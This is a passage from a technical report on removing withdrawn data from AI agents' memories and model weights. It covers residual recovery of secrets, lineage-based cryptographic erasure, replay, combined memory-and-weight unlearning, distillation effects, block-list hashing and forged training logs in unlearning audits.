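When the researchers deleted a disclosure, they also deleted every summary and fact derived from it. The supporting messages survived because they were not derived from the disclosure, so even a complete record of what came from it would not have led to them.

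The researchers then tried a more thorough cleanup, in which each system searched for 20 messages related to the deletion request and a language model chose ten of them to delete. Ten is more than any of the minimal cuts required, yet residual recovery was still 39–76%. In the message-by-message system with DeepSeek's model, native recovery fell to 10.3% and residual recovery to 44.3%. The agent's own search therefore missed more than three-quarters of the secrets that its memory could still reveal.

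One of the secrets was that a company had hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. Working this out takes four facts: the hiring, the firm's owner, her marriage and her husband's job. Two messages support each fact, so 2⁴ = 16 combinations of messages reveal the secret, and deleting both messages for any one fact removes every combination. The first 20 search results included two of these messages, but they supported different facts. The model deleted both, but each fact still had its other message, so the secret could still be worked out. The model deleted both messages about the marriage only when it had 50 results to choose from.

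The main weakness was the search, because a supporting message may share few words with the deletion request. In tests on 144 of the secrets, the results followed a simple pattern, where *k* is the average number of supporting messages removed:

residual recovery (%) ≈ 13 × (8.2 − *k*)

By this formula, recovery reaches zero only after about eight deletions, which remove nearly all the supporting messages. Deleting three well-chosen messages would be enough for the average secret.

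These percentages don't show how often a real user's secrets would come out. The researchers planted the trails, and nobody knows how common such trails are in ordinary conversations. For residual recovery, they also gave the model exactly the right records, which a curious colleague would not have.

### Derived copies after the source is gone

A summary that repeats a deleted message is a simpler problem. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an invented private code, built a summary from its stored records, and then deleted the record that contained the code. A matched agent went through the same steps without receiving the code, which rules out lucky guesses.

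A single direct question recovered the code from Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, in 136 of 200 cases (68%). The figure was 64% in a test using types of codes and wording that were held back from the rest of the study. Neither the matched agent nor an agent whose memory had no summaries ever produced a code.

The 68% recovery rate is not very surprising, because the summary just joined the text of the records. In a quarter of the cases, the code was split across separate records, and the model never put the parts together. In the other 150 cases, it recovered 91% of the codes.

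In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers removed every complete copy of the code but left its three parts (a region, a word and a number) in separate records, along with a rule for joining them. Three small models rebuilt the exact code in 62–99% of cases. Anyone searching the memory for the full code would have found nothing and might have reported a successful deletion. When the number was missing, no model recovered the full code, but the models still revealed the region and the word in at least 66% of cases.

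Saleh and colleagues also found that a scoring program can miss a leak. The other two models, Mistral and Phi-3, scored zero in one test because the program read a different field from the one the prompt specified. But the code was in 77 of Mistral's 104 replies and 78 of Phi-3's 104.

Deleting every record with a traceable link to the source reduced recovery to zero, but the test software had logged all of those links. The study used short codes, which are easy to check for, in memories built to contain them. A language model's summary might drop an address or reword it so that nobody finds it.

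### Facts marked as outdated

Agents can also act on information that their memory has already marked as invalid. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an old company policy and its replacement. The old policy allowed something harmful, such as sending personal data to outside vendors, and the new one prohibited it. They then asked an ordinary question, and a language model chose between a safe and an unsafe action.

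In one set of tests, the researchers marked the old policy as revoked when they wrote it into memory. In the other, they supplied plain text announcing the change, and the system had to detect it.

| System | Old policy already marked | System had to notice the change |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned it, ranked first | Recorded the change in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| Mem0, default settings | Withheld it | Recorded no change; kept both policies |
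| Mem0, set to include expired records | Returned it, ranked first | Recorded no change; kept both policies |
| LangMem | Deleted it | Recorded no change; kept both policies |
| cognee | Deleted it | Recorded no change; kept both policies |
| Zep | Its interface doesn't allow this | Recorded the change in 6 of 9 scenarios, but hid the mark from applications |

With Graphiti and the altered Mem0, agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). The model received the text of both policies but not the mark on the outdated one, so its input did not show which was current. Instructing the model to ignore outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%. Filtering out marked records before they reached the model reduced it to zero.

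The researchers conclude that no system enforces revocation by default. This is too strong for policies that were already marked, since Mem0 withheld them under its default settings. The second set of tests, which is closer to ordinary use, supports the conclusion better.

These results are only indirect evidence of what happens when someone withdraws their data. The researchers tested contradicted policies rather than deletion requests, and several of these systems are designed to keep old facts.

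Shen and colleagues also built a guard that withholds the older of two conflicting facts, even if neither is marked. It would not withhold the woman's address, because the address doesn't conflict with any other fact.

### What users of the main assistants can delete

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, and a user has to clear each of them separately. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory does not remove mentions of it from past chats. To remove a fact, the user has to delete the saved memory and the original chat, then look for it in the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), files and apps. The summary may not show everything that ChatGPT can use.

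ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes it less likely to bring up the information but doesn't delete the source. If a user stops ChatGPT from referring to past chats, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from them for deletion within 30 days but keeps the chats. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

Claude saves its memory as separate topics while the user chats. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that deleting a conversation does not delete the memory entries made from it. A user can delete individual topics or ask Claude in a chat to forget something. "Pause" keeps the existing memory but stops Claude from using it, while "Reset" permanently deletes all of it.

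Claude's older memory design kept one summary of the user's chats and updated it every 24 hours. As of August 2026, Anthropic said that deleted conversations also dropped out of that summary. The newer design responds faster to what a user says, but the user now has to delete the chat and the memory separately.

The rules for organisations have changed too. In August, all members' entries disappeared immediately if an owner switched memory off. Now the entries stay, and members cannot view or delete them until the owner switches memory back on. If an organisation has set its own retention period for chats, Anthropic may also apply it to memory and delete entries not updated within that period.

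Some information never enters Claude's memory. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* lists government identity numbers, criminal history and immigration status among the examples. Health and similar topics are off by default. A home address is in neither group, and Claude's memory normally covers people and places in a user's life.

Deleting a Gemini chat also deletes documents and apps created in it, along with the related activity record, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. Users can also save facts about themselves on a separate settings page, described in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Google does not list those facts among what is deleted with a chat.

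Only the account holder can use these controls. The woman has no account with the customer's agent and may not know that it has a note about her. If she found out, she would have to ask the customer to delete it, and the customer would need to find the chat, the saved fact, the summary and the profile entry.

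## Erasing what an agent derived from deleted data

Lineage is the record of which items an agent used to write each item it stored. It forms a graph, with an arrow from each item to everything the agent wrote from it. The items that an agent used to write something are its parents. In this section, inputs are items that come from outside the agent, such as a user's message or a retrieved passage, and so have no parents.

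The closure of an item is the item itself plus everything reachable from it by following the arrows. In the customer's store, the arrows run from the retrieved passage to the agent's message, from the message to the fact and the summary, and from both of those to the profile entry. The closure of the passage therefore contains all five items, while the closure of the fact contains only the fact and the profile entry.

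### Which items count as parents

When the agent writes something, the software has to record its parents, and there are two main rules for choosing them. Under the *sound rule*, every item in the model's prompt is a parent, including recent messages and retrieved memories that turn out to be irrelevant. Under the *attributed rule*, the software picks only the items that seem to have mattered, such as the three whose embeddings are closest to the new text.

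*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives a short argument that only the sound rule confines the influence of a deleted item. Under that rule, an item's parents are everything the model read when writing it. The first item the agent wrote that lies outside the planning report's closure has no parents in the closure, because otherwise it would be in the closure too. The model therefore wrote it without seeing the report or anything derived from it. The same reasoning applies in turn to each later item outside the closure. Under the attributed rule, the argument fails at the first step, because the model may have read the report even though the software recorded no link. For example, a summary of twenty messages might list three about the hearing as its parents and still contain an address from a fourth.

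But the sound rule can delete far too much. Chat software usually puts the last exchange into every prompt, so each reply is derived from the one before it, and under the rule, deleting the first message also deletes the rest of the conversation. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) describes DeLLM, which avoids this by building each prompt from the user's question and at most five similar stored messages.

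Ohrimenko tested DeLLM on 100 invented people, each described in ten statements. After a deletion, GPT-4.1-nano correctly answered 2.5% of questions about the deleted facts, compared with 1% when it had no memory at all. With DeLLM, it still answered every question about the other facts correctly. A simpler system deleted whatever resembled the request. To forget as much as DeLLM did, it had to delete so many messages that its accuracy on the other facts fell to 25.8%. The test was fairly easy for lineage because the ten statements were mostly separate facts.

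### Keys that follow the lineage

Even with a complete graph, an operator still has to remove every copy of every item in a closure, including copies in backups. Ameur and colleagues' system, Linera, relies on cryptographic erasure instead, and calculates each item's key as follows:

key of an input = F(secret, tag)

key of a derived item = H(keys of all its parents, F(secret, tag))

The tag is a random label for the item. F turns the store's secret and a tag into a number, and H combines its inputs into a result that nobody can calculate without all of them.

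The operator can remove F's value for one tag and keep all the others. The secret starts as a single number at the top of a branching tree. Hashing a number gives the two numbers below it, and nobody can work backwards from a lower number to a higher one. Linera's tree has 32 levels below the top, but a tree with three works the same way and has eight tags, from 000 to 111. To remove the value for the item tagged 010, the software discards the top number and keeps three lower ones, from which it can calculate the values for 100 to 111, for 000 and 001, and for 011. No combination of those three numbers gives the value for 010.

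This operation is called a puncture. If 010 is the passage from the planning report, its key is gone. The key of the agent's message depended on that key, so it is gone too, and so are the keys of the fact, the summary and the profile entry. The software doesn't need to find any of these items, so the puncture also works on old backups and on deleted rows that remain on disk. Each derived item has its own value in the formula, which lets a user delete a wrong fact without deleting the message it came from.

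The search index needs similar treatment, because embeddings can reveal text. Linera stores embeddings in encrypted groups called shards, which held up to 64 each in the agent tests. Each shard's key depends on the keys of all the items in it. Before a puncture, the software decrypts the affected shards. Afterwards, it rebuilds them without the deleted items and encrypts them under new keys. Old copies of those shards can no longer be decrypted.

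With a million stored items, a deletion took about 9 milliseconds. Ameur and colleagues prove that the deleted contents stay hidden from an attacker who later obtains all the files and the current secret. The proof assumes the attacker never had an earlier version of the secret, so the operator has to keep the secret out of backups. The list of parents is also unencrypted, so an intruder could see that a deleted item existed and how many others came from it.

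### What an attacker could still recover

To test Linera, Ameur and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write memories from ten long conversations totaling 5,953 turns. They had added 71 turns containing invented secrets, such as a door code and the name of a building manager. They then deleted those turns and, acting as an attacker with every file and the current keys, searched for the secrets.

After ordinary deletion, 70 of the 71 secrets were still recoverable in some form. Encrypting each item under a separate, unrelated key reduced this only to 67, as did using epoch keys. Both methods protected the original turns, but in 60 cases the model had copied the exact secret into a summary or fact, and those copies had their own keys. The other seven leaks were weaker. For example, a surviving memory might mention only that there was a door code, or an embedding might let an attacker pick the true sentence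 out of 100 candidates.

With Linera and the sound rule, the attacker recovered nothing, but that follows from the design, so the results for the other methods are more informative. With the attributed rule, the topics of 13 secrets leaked, which shows that the missing links are a practical problem.

The researchers also examined version 2.2.1 of Mem0's open-source software. They gave it six messages containing three secrets, and it wrote 11 memories. They searched for memories about each secret and deleted the three they found. No active memory contained a secret after that, but all three secrets were still on disk. Mem0's delete command copies a memory's old text into a history table, and the vector database had also kept the text.

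In a developer guide, Mem0 promises "absolute physical data removal" when a memory layer organises data by user. Elsewhere, it warns that conversation logs and backups need their own deletion controls. But the history table is part of Mem0's own software. Ameur and colleagues tested the open-source version, and Mem0's hosted service may handle deletion differently.

### How much else disappears

The sound rule also erases memories whose only connection to the deleted item is that it was in the model's prompt when they were created. In an earlier run with a smaller model, deleting a single turn erased an average of 58 derived memories and as many as 234.

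The expected loss is easy to calculate. Suppose a memory has *f* turns behind it, counting those it inherited through earlier summaries, and users delete a random share *p* of all turns. Each turn survives with probability 1 − *p*. The memory survives only if all *f* of them do, so

probability that a memory survives = (1 − p)^f

Ameur and colleagues call *f* the fan-in. When the model wrote facts from four turns at a time, the average fan-in was 3.8. If users delete 1% of turns, the formula predicts a loss of 3.7% (0.99^3.8 = 0.963), and the measured loss was 3.8%. When the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, the average fan-in was 181.5. For the same 1% deletion, the formula predicts a loss of 83.9% (0.99^181.5 = 0.161), but the measured loss was 73.0%.

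Most of this gap comes from putting an average into the formula. Two memories, one derived from 3 turns and the other from 360, also have an average fan-in of 181.5. The first survives 97% of the time and the second 3%, so the expected loss is about 50%, while the formula gives 84% for the average fan-in. Real memories vary similarly because a summary written early in a conversation has little to draw on, and later ones inherit everything behind the earlier ones. When the researchers applied the formula to each memory's own fan-in and averaged the results, they got 77.2%. The remaining four points may be due to chance. They made only three random selections of turns to delete, and memories that share turns disappear together, so a single selection can be far from the average.

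Real withdrawals are not random either. If the newspaper's articles are all about local planning, many of the agent's memories probably derive from several of them at once. Deleting the articles should then erase fewer memories than deleting the same number of randomly chosen turns.

### Smaller windows and rewritten memories

One remedy is to show the model less when it writes. The other is to rewrite the lost memories from whatever survives, which the researchers call re-derivation. They tested both by asking the agent questions whose supporting turns had not been deleted. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which measure how well an answer's words match those of the correct answer.

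| Turns deleted | Session summaries | Session summaries, rewritten | Four-turn windows | Four-turn windows, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | – | 31.8 | – |
| 1% | 13.8 | 27.9 | 30.7 | 31.8 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 27.3 | 26.6 | 31.9 |

Deleting 1% of turns halved the score with session summaries but barely changed it with four-turn windows. Rewriting the memories restored the score in both cases. The model took 19 minutes to rewrite the summaries for 169 sessions, but had to rewrite only 57 of the four-turn windows. The rewritten memories are derived only from surviving items, so they don't bring the deleted data back.

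Rewriting depends on the original turns still being there. A system that discards them, as LightMem does, would have much less to work from.

Summarising in short windows also led to better answers before any deletion, perhaps because a small model loses details when it summarises a long session. A stronger model might not show the same advantage. With short windows, however, the model copied 68 of the 71 secrets word for word, compared with 60 when it summarised whole sessions, so an operator who shortens the windows without recording lineage may leave more for an attacker to find.

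Mem0 shows its model the last ten messages by default, which makes the sound rule delete too many memories. When Ameur and colleagues connected Mem0 to Linera and deleted two of six messages, only 1 of the 11 memories survived. In a longer test with 60 messages, 3 of 130 memories survived.

### Withdrawing first and repairing later

Other designs delete derived memory without using encryption. Ameur and colleagues describe one, ForgetAgent, which deletes items across several layers of memory and issues a receipt. They object that the user still has to trust the store afterwards, because the files may still contain the deleted text.

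*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on keeping the agent useful. The system first takes the whole closure out of service, so the agent cannot act on any of it during the repair. It then chooses a set of items to rebuild, weighing their value against the resources needed to repair them. The set must include any other rebuilt items that those items depend on. The agent can use a rebuilt item again only after it passes a set of checks.

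Many items are never restored after a deletion. In ToolBench, a collection of tasks using software tools, the system restored 22.4% of the items it considered repairable. In MemoryArena, which tests memory over long tasks, it restored only 5.1%, mostly because it could not rebuild records and final answers without the deleted item. Trying to repair everything would have restored 24.6% and 5.5%, but taken much more work.

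The system also depends on complete lineage. Zhao and colleagues removed some of the recorded links at random and measured how many affected items stayed in service:

| Links missing | Affected items still in service |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

The loss is so large because one missing link hides everything beyond it. The figures are close to 1 − (1 − *q*)^19, where *q* is the share of missing links. This is the loss we would expect if a single chain of 19 links joined each item to the deleted one. With *q* = 1%, the formula gives 17.4%.

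Linera has the same weakness, because a key protects an item only through its recorded parents. A tool that reads memory while bypassing the software that records lineage would leave no link. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a survey of 180 sources, found that the direct evidence on protecting agent memory came from controlled tests. It is therefore unclear how complete lineage would be in a busy commercial product.

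### Running the agent again without the input

A deletion may also come while the agent is still working. By then its prompt may contain summaries and unfinished plans based on the deleted item. The model also caches intermediate calculations for the text it has read, so that it doesn't have to process that text again. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, aim to put the agent in the state it would have reached without the item.

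Suppose a session has *T* steps and the item arrives at step *τ*. The first *τ* − 1 steps would have been the same without the item, so the software returns to the end of step *τ* − 1, removes the item and reruns the remaining *T* − *τ* + 1 steps. If the woman's address arrives at step 31 of 40, the agent repeats ten steps. The method resembles Abdullah X's replay of a training log and has the same drawback. If the item arrives early, nearly everything has to be repeated.

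In three sets of test sessions, the agent still disclosed the item in 86–100% of cases when only the stored record was deleted, exactly as often as with no deletion. After a replay, it never disclosed the item. The replay processed an average of 133 tokens, compared with 1,235 for a complete restart. However, half of the later turns in these sessions were unrelated to the deleted item, which reduced the number of tokens the replay had to process.

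A further experiment measured influence through the agent's choices. The agent had to choose between two nearly identical providers after the user had withdrawn a preference against one of them. An agent that had never seen the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time. With only the stored record deleted, the agent avoided it every time. When the researchers removed the preference from the session but kept the agent's notes, the agent avoided it 80% of the time. The agent didn't mention the preference in any of these cases, so a search of its answers would not have revealed the problem. The replayed agent avoided the provider 32% of the time, the same rate as the agent that had never seen the preference.

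Replay cannot undo an email that the agent has already sent. It also assumes that the user would have said the same things without the deleted item. A customer who replied, "I'll write to 14 Mill Lane," would not have sent that message if the address had been missing from the session, and the software can't determine what the customer would have written instead. Ameur and colleagues add that replay is resource-intensive and leaves the old data in storage. Replay is better suited to removing a recent mistake from a single session than an article the agent read a year ago.

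### Dropping memories before anyone asks

An agent that stores less has less to erase later. *Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes MaRS, a memory store that records each item's origin, sensitivity and size. When the store exceeds its budget, it drops or summarises items according to a retention policy. Alqithami compared six policies in 300 simulated runs. A mixture of them scored best overall, at about 0.911, on a measure combining coherence, completed goals, social recall, privacy and cost.

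Like dropping memories by age, this doesn't fulfil a withdrawal of consent, because a policy may keep the planning report for its usefulness. Summarising old memories to save space could even make later deletion harder, since each summary then derives from many memories. MaRS does record where items came from, and an operator could use those records to find the items' closures.

### What lineage cannot reach

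Lineage covers what an agent wrote into its store, but not the model's weights, which may also hold the address. Some agents also store skills as small adapters, which are weights too. Zhao and colleagues tested one of these and found that withdrawing the stored items raised the score for suppressing the deleted data only from 8.7% to 12.5%. Adding an approximate unlearning method raised it to 86.4%.

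The argument for the sound rule also assumes that no other input carries the same information. If the customer typed the woman's address in a separate message, that message has its own key and its own closure, and someone has to delete it as well. The same is true of the messages about the bakery, which together reveal the address even though none of them came from the report. Ohrimenko suggests showing users everything a deletion would remove and asking them to confirm it. That would help the customer notice a deletion that goes too far, but the list wouldn't include a related message the software had missed.

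A puncture also can't affect text that left the store unencrypted. If the customer has already emailed the briefing to a colleague, the colleague still has the woman's address.

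## How deleted data returns, and copies out of reach

Suppose the developer has rebuilt its index without the newspaper's articles but hasn't retrained the model, and the customer's agent no longer stores the planning report or anything written from it. A week later the customer asks where the main objector lives. The agent's search finds nothing, but the model generates "14 Mill Lane" from its weights, and the software saves the answer as a new memory. No recorded link connects this memory to the planning report, so deleting the report again would not remove the memory. This is called backflow, the return of deleted data to one store from another that still holds it.

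Data can also move from memory into the weights. If the developer fine-tunes its next model on customers' chats, the training data may include a chat that contains the address. A filter that drops everything from the newspaper's website would let that chat through, because the text came from a customer.

A crawler may collect the report again from the other newspaper's reprint, and an agent with live web search can open the reprint while answering a question. In 2026, *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* proposed "agentic tool unlearning" for the second case. After editing the weights, the developer trains the agent not to recover the removed facts through its tools. The training includes ordinary tool tasks so that the agent doesn't stop using tools altogether.

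Restoring an old backup also brings the articles back. If the operator kept its record of deletions in the same database, the restored record won't include deletions made after the backup, so the operator needs a copy of the record elsewhere to know what to delete again.

These routes make it risky to test one store at a time. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) edited two models to remove information about some of TOFU's invented authors, then gave the models a memory store and a search tool. One editing method cut Qwen3-8B's score on the removed authors from 43.6% to 16.8%, the lowest of three methods. With memory and search attached, the same edited model scored 36.9%, the highest of the three.

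This may not be backflow, though it looks like it. According to a note in the paper, the memory and search tool held no record of the removed authors. The score on the authors to be kept also rose, from 19.1% to 63.0%, so the extra context may have helped a damaged model answer. The safer conclusion is that a test of the weights alone does not predict what the whole agent will output.

### Clearing memory and weights together

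In *Agentic Unlearning* (February 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues proposed Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU), which clears the memory before editing the weights.

In the memory step, the software puts the identifiers of the withdrawn memories on a block list that every search checks. It follows their lineage to find summaries and other items written from them, deletes those that depended only on withdrawn memories, and keeps those that still have another source. Then it deletes the withdrawn memories and their embeddings. It rebuilds the search index whenever the block list grows past 100 entries.

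Keeping shared items is a weakness. A profile entry written from both the planning report and the council's minutes would stay, including any information from the report. The paper's formal definition requires deleting that entry, but the procedure the paper describes would keep it.

The weight step trains the model to minimise

loss = error on the retain set + λ × T² × difference from a random model on the forget set

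The random model is an untrained network, which spreads its probability widely over the possible next tokens. The temperature T flattens both models' probabilities before the comparison, and λ sets the strength of the forgetting. Unlike gradient ascent, this loss stops changing the edited model once that model is as uncertain as the random one.

The order matters because the agent's memory supplies text to the model. If withdrawn records could still be retrieved while the weights were being updated, the model could relearn them during training. This argument is sensible, but the paper's comparisons only leave out one step or the other and don't reverse the order.

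The main test used a medical model with 8 billion weights and a forget set of 100 exam questions:

| Version | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on unseen questions | Membership inference (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory step only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weight step only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both steps | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

In a separate check of the memory, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78% to 14%, while accuracy on the retained records went from 54% to 56%.

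The drop to 73% may mean that SBU removed general medical knowledge along with the records. The original model did about as well on unseen questions as on the forget set, so a model that had never trained on those 100 questions would probably also get about 90% of them right. The membership result is better evidence of removal, and on that test the two steps together did better than either alone.

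In their November 2026 survey of personal agents, Lin and colleagues point out that these were public medical questions, not one user's history built up over time. SBU also only marks shared items as invalid, and its lineage tracking can miss information passed between agents. Lin and colleagues describe the weight step as flattening the model's outputs, which is different from erasing data from the weights.

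### When models teach each other

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher also learns from its students, withdrawn data can return to it. Ding, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge Lineage for Federated Unlearning under Mutual Distillation*, simulated a server with a 7-billion-weight teacher and 50 devices with smaller students. In each round, the students learned from the teacher's outputs and the teacher learned from theirs.

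After ten rounds, the researchers removed one device's data from the teacher only. Over the next ten rounds, the teacher's score on that data rose again by up to 4.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 after full retraining. When the removed data consisted of planted wrong answers, the teacher's rate of giving those answers rose by up to 24 points.

Whether the influence fades depends on how often it is copied. In a simplified version of their model, each participant keeps a share *k* of the influence after a round of other training and picks up a further amount, set by *g*, from each model that teaches it. With one teacher and *n* identical students, the influence eventually changes each round by a factor of

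k × (1 + g√n)

The square root arises because influence passes from the teacher to *n* students and back in two rounds, which multiplies it by *n* × g², or g√n per round. With *k* = 0.8 and *g* = 0.05, the factor is 0.88 for four students, so the influence fades. For 50 students it is 1.08, so even a small remainder grows until the models can absorb no more.

The researchers' method, HERD, uses lineage to find the models most likely to spread the data and corrects those as well. It held the teacher's rebound to 0.5 points in the first test and 5 points in the planted-answer test. In the first test, it corrected about 16 of the 52 places that could hold the data and took 83 seconds, compared with 4,035 seconds for retraining. About a fifth of the devices were offline at any time, and they can return with their old copies. HERD therefore estimates how much of the deleted data's influence a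 returning device still carries and, if it is too much, corrects the device before accepting its outputs.

### What a distilled model inherits

More often, teaching goes one way, from a large model to a small one. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-weight teacher on a million web texts and trained a smaller student to match its next-token probabilities on the same texts. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a text and checked whether it wrote the next 50 exactly. The student did so for 0.07% of the texts, compared with 0.17% for a model of the same size trained on them in the ordinary way.

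The teacher had memorised 1,955 texts that this ordinary small model had not, and the student inherited only 18 of them. A student trained on text the teacher had generated inherited 50. Outsiders usually train a student this way when they can obtain a model's answers but not its probabilities.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers removed the 706 memorised texts from the student's training data and trained a new student from the same teacher. The new student memorised only four texts, none of them among the 706. This is the most useful result for the newspaper, because leaving its articles out of the distillation data should prevent most exact copying, even if the teacher can reproduce them word for word. The result is less reassuring for the woman, because a test for 50-token copies would miss a ten-token address.

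Distillation can also make an edit harder to undo. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained small models on English and Korean, suppressed the Korean with standard editing methods, and distilled the edited models into students with random starting weights. The students relearned Korean much more slowly than the edited models did, and some were nearly as slow as a model that had never trained on it.

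A student model that started from the original weights relearned Korean quickly, even after the researchers had trained it to give almost the same outputs as a model that had never learned the language. Two models can therefore behave alike while one still has the removed ability in its weights.

A cheaper version adds noise to the edited model's weights and repairs the damage by distillation. At its strongest setting, it made relearning as hard as it is for a retrained model, using 60–80% of the computing power that retraining needs. For the newspaper's developer, that would be $4.4–5.9 million instead of $7.4 million. A developer that was going to distil a smaller model anyway would pay little extra. However, these experiments removed broad abilities, and the results may differ for removing 5,000 articles among billions.

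### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Experiments on "subliminal learning", which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, suggest that distillation could pass some of a teacher model's influence to a student even if a developer checks the teacher's outputs for withdrawn material. The researchers told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number or a separator, then fine-tuned a student on the lists. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often.

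Hidden transfer normally requires the student and teacher to share a starting model. Ding and colleagues, citing that work, allow for it in HERD only between models with the same base.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile. With a small adapter, the share of a Qwen student's answers that mentioned cats rose from 9.5% to 39.0%. With an adapter 16 times larger, the share was 1.4%, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also disappeared when they tested the small-adapter student without the standard opening instruction it had seen in training, and only 2.6% of its answers mentioned cats. Llama 3.1 showed almost no effect.

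"Artifact" may be too strong a word for the original results, which were most consistent in OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. But these experiments concerned a general tendency, a liking for cats, and they give no reason to think that lists of numbers would carry a specific fact like the woman's address.

### Copies the developer cannot change

If the developer has published a model's weights, it can release a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it can't alter the copies they have downloaded. Some of them will have fine-tuned their copies and published the resulting models, and correcting the original doesn't change those models either. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) compares the knowledge in such models to genes, because each model inherits its parent's knowledge and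 fine-tuning changes or erases some of it.

If 40 teams fine-tune the model and five others build on each result, the model has 240 descendants. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) explains that checking compliance with a base model's licence means tracing its descendants to grandchildren and beyond, and that similarity between two models does not prove that one came from the other. A newspaper trying to find out which models descend from one trained on its articles would have the same difficulty.

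Adapters are easier to deal with if their owners store them separately from the base model, because an owner can then attach the adapter to the corrected base, though it may need more training to work well. Distilled student models are harder to trace because they may contain none of the teacher's weights.

The developer may also have passed the articles themselves to partners, such as a company that labels data. The developer can send these partners the list of withdrawn articles and ask them to delete their copies, and the law may require it to notify them. It has to rely on their word that they deleted the copies unless the contract lets it check.

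### Keeping a list of what must not return

A block list, like an output filter, has to keep some trace of what it blocks. SBU keeps only identifiers, which reveal very little but don't match the same text when it arrives under a new identifier. HERD's server keeps the withdrawn data and compares every later transfer with it, which catches more but leaves a full copy on the server.

Hashing is a compromise. A hash function turns a text into a short code that is always the same for that text, and nobody can calculate the text from the code. A hash of the whole report would miss a reprint with one changed word, so the developer could instead hash every run of eight consecutive words. A 400-word report has 393 such runs. Changing one word affects at most eight of them, so at least 385 still match. An exact 100-word quotation matches 93, but a paraphrase may match none.

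Ordinary hashes are easy to attack by guessing. If the woman's town has 20,000 addresses, anyone who obtains the list can hash every address almost instantly and see which one matches. Hashes of overlapping eight-word runs are also weak. Someone who knows the report's first seven words can try 50,000 possible eighth words until one matches, then repeat the process for the next word. Recovering the whole report takes at most about 20 million guesses, which a computer can make quickly.

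The developer can prevent this with a keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into every calculation, so that a stolen list is useless without the key. But the developer can still use the key to test guesses itself, and it can't destroy the key because the list would stop working.

This matters a good deal to the woman but little to the newspaper, which published the articles itself. The developer should also avoid blocking her address everywhere, because she lives above her bakery and its customers need to find it. Blocking the address only near her name, or near a description of her as the objector, would do less harm but miss more cases.

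### The newspaper's withdrawal, in order

The developer can avoid some repeated work by dealing with the sources of new copies first.

1. Stop ingestion. The developer pauses the newspaper's feed and any job that is copying its articles. It saves the list of 5,000 identifiers, because the later steps need it to find copies.

2. Block re-collection. It applies the block list to its crawler, other suppliers' feeds and its agents' search tools. If it cleared the index first, the next crawl could fill it again.

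3. Clear the index, then the caches. In the opposite order, a user's question could put an answer from the old index back in the cache. The developer also clears the replicas and stores its record of deletions outside the backups.

4. Clear agent memories and their descendants. This comes after the index because an agent could otherwise retrieve the report again and write another note. The developer can do this for agents it runs, but has to ask the customer to clear its own.

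5. Exclude the articles from future training. The developer checks chat logs and model-written text as well as the original files, since either may repeat the articles. It has to do this before editing the weights, or the data it uses to preserve the model's other abilities might teach the articles back.

6. Treat the current weights, by retraining, editing or replacing the model.

If a developer removes the data from the weights last, the old model can write it back into agent memories that have already been cleaned. This could continue for months if the developer waits for its next scheduled model. The developer can reduce the problem by filtering the model's output from the first day, both what agents save and what users see. After changing the model, it should search the memories again for anything the filter missed.

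## Checking that data has been removed

Suppose the developer finishes all six steps and tells the newspaper and the woman that their data has been removed. Neither can see the developer's servers. The newspaper could hire an auditor, and a court might give that auditor access to the weights, but the auditor couldn't determine from the weights alone whether the data had been removed.

### The same weights, with or without the record

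*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that training can reach practically the same weights with or without a given record. The argument starts from a training log, which lists the weights after each update and the batch of records used for it. An auditor checks the log by repeating the updates and comparing the results with the logged weights. Because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, the auditor accepts any difference below a small threshold.

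A dishonest developer can exploit that threshold through what Thudi and colleagues call forging. For each batch that contains the planning report, the developer looks for another batch without it that would change the weights in almost the same way. The developer then writes the second batch into the log in place of the first and leaves the weights alone. The log still passes the check, but it now describes a run in which the report never appeared.

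Forging is possible because each update is an average, and averages over large batches resemble one another. If σ² is the variance of the update from a single record, the average over *b* records falls within a distance ε of the overall mean with a probability of at least

1 − σ² / (b × ε²)

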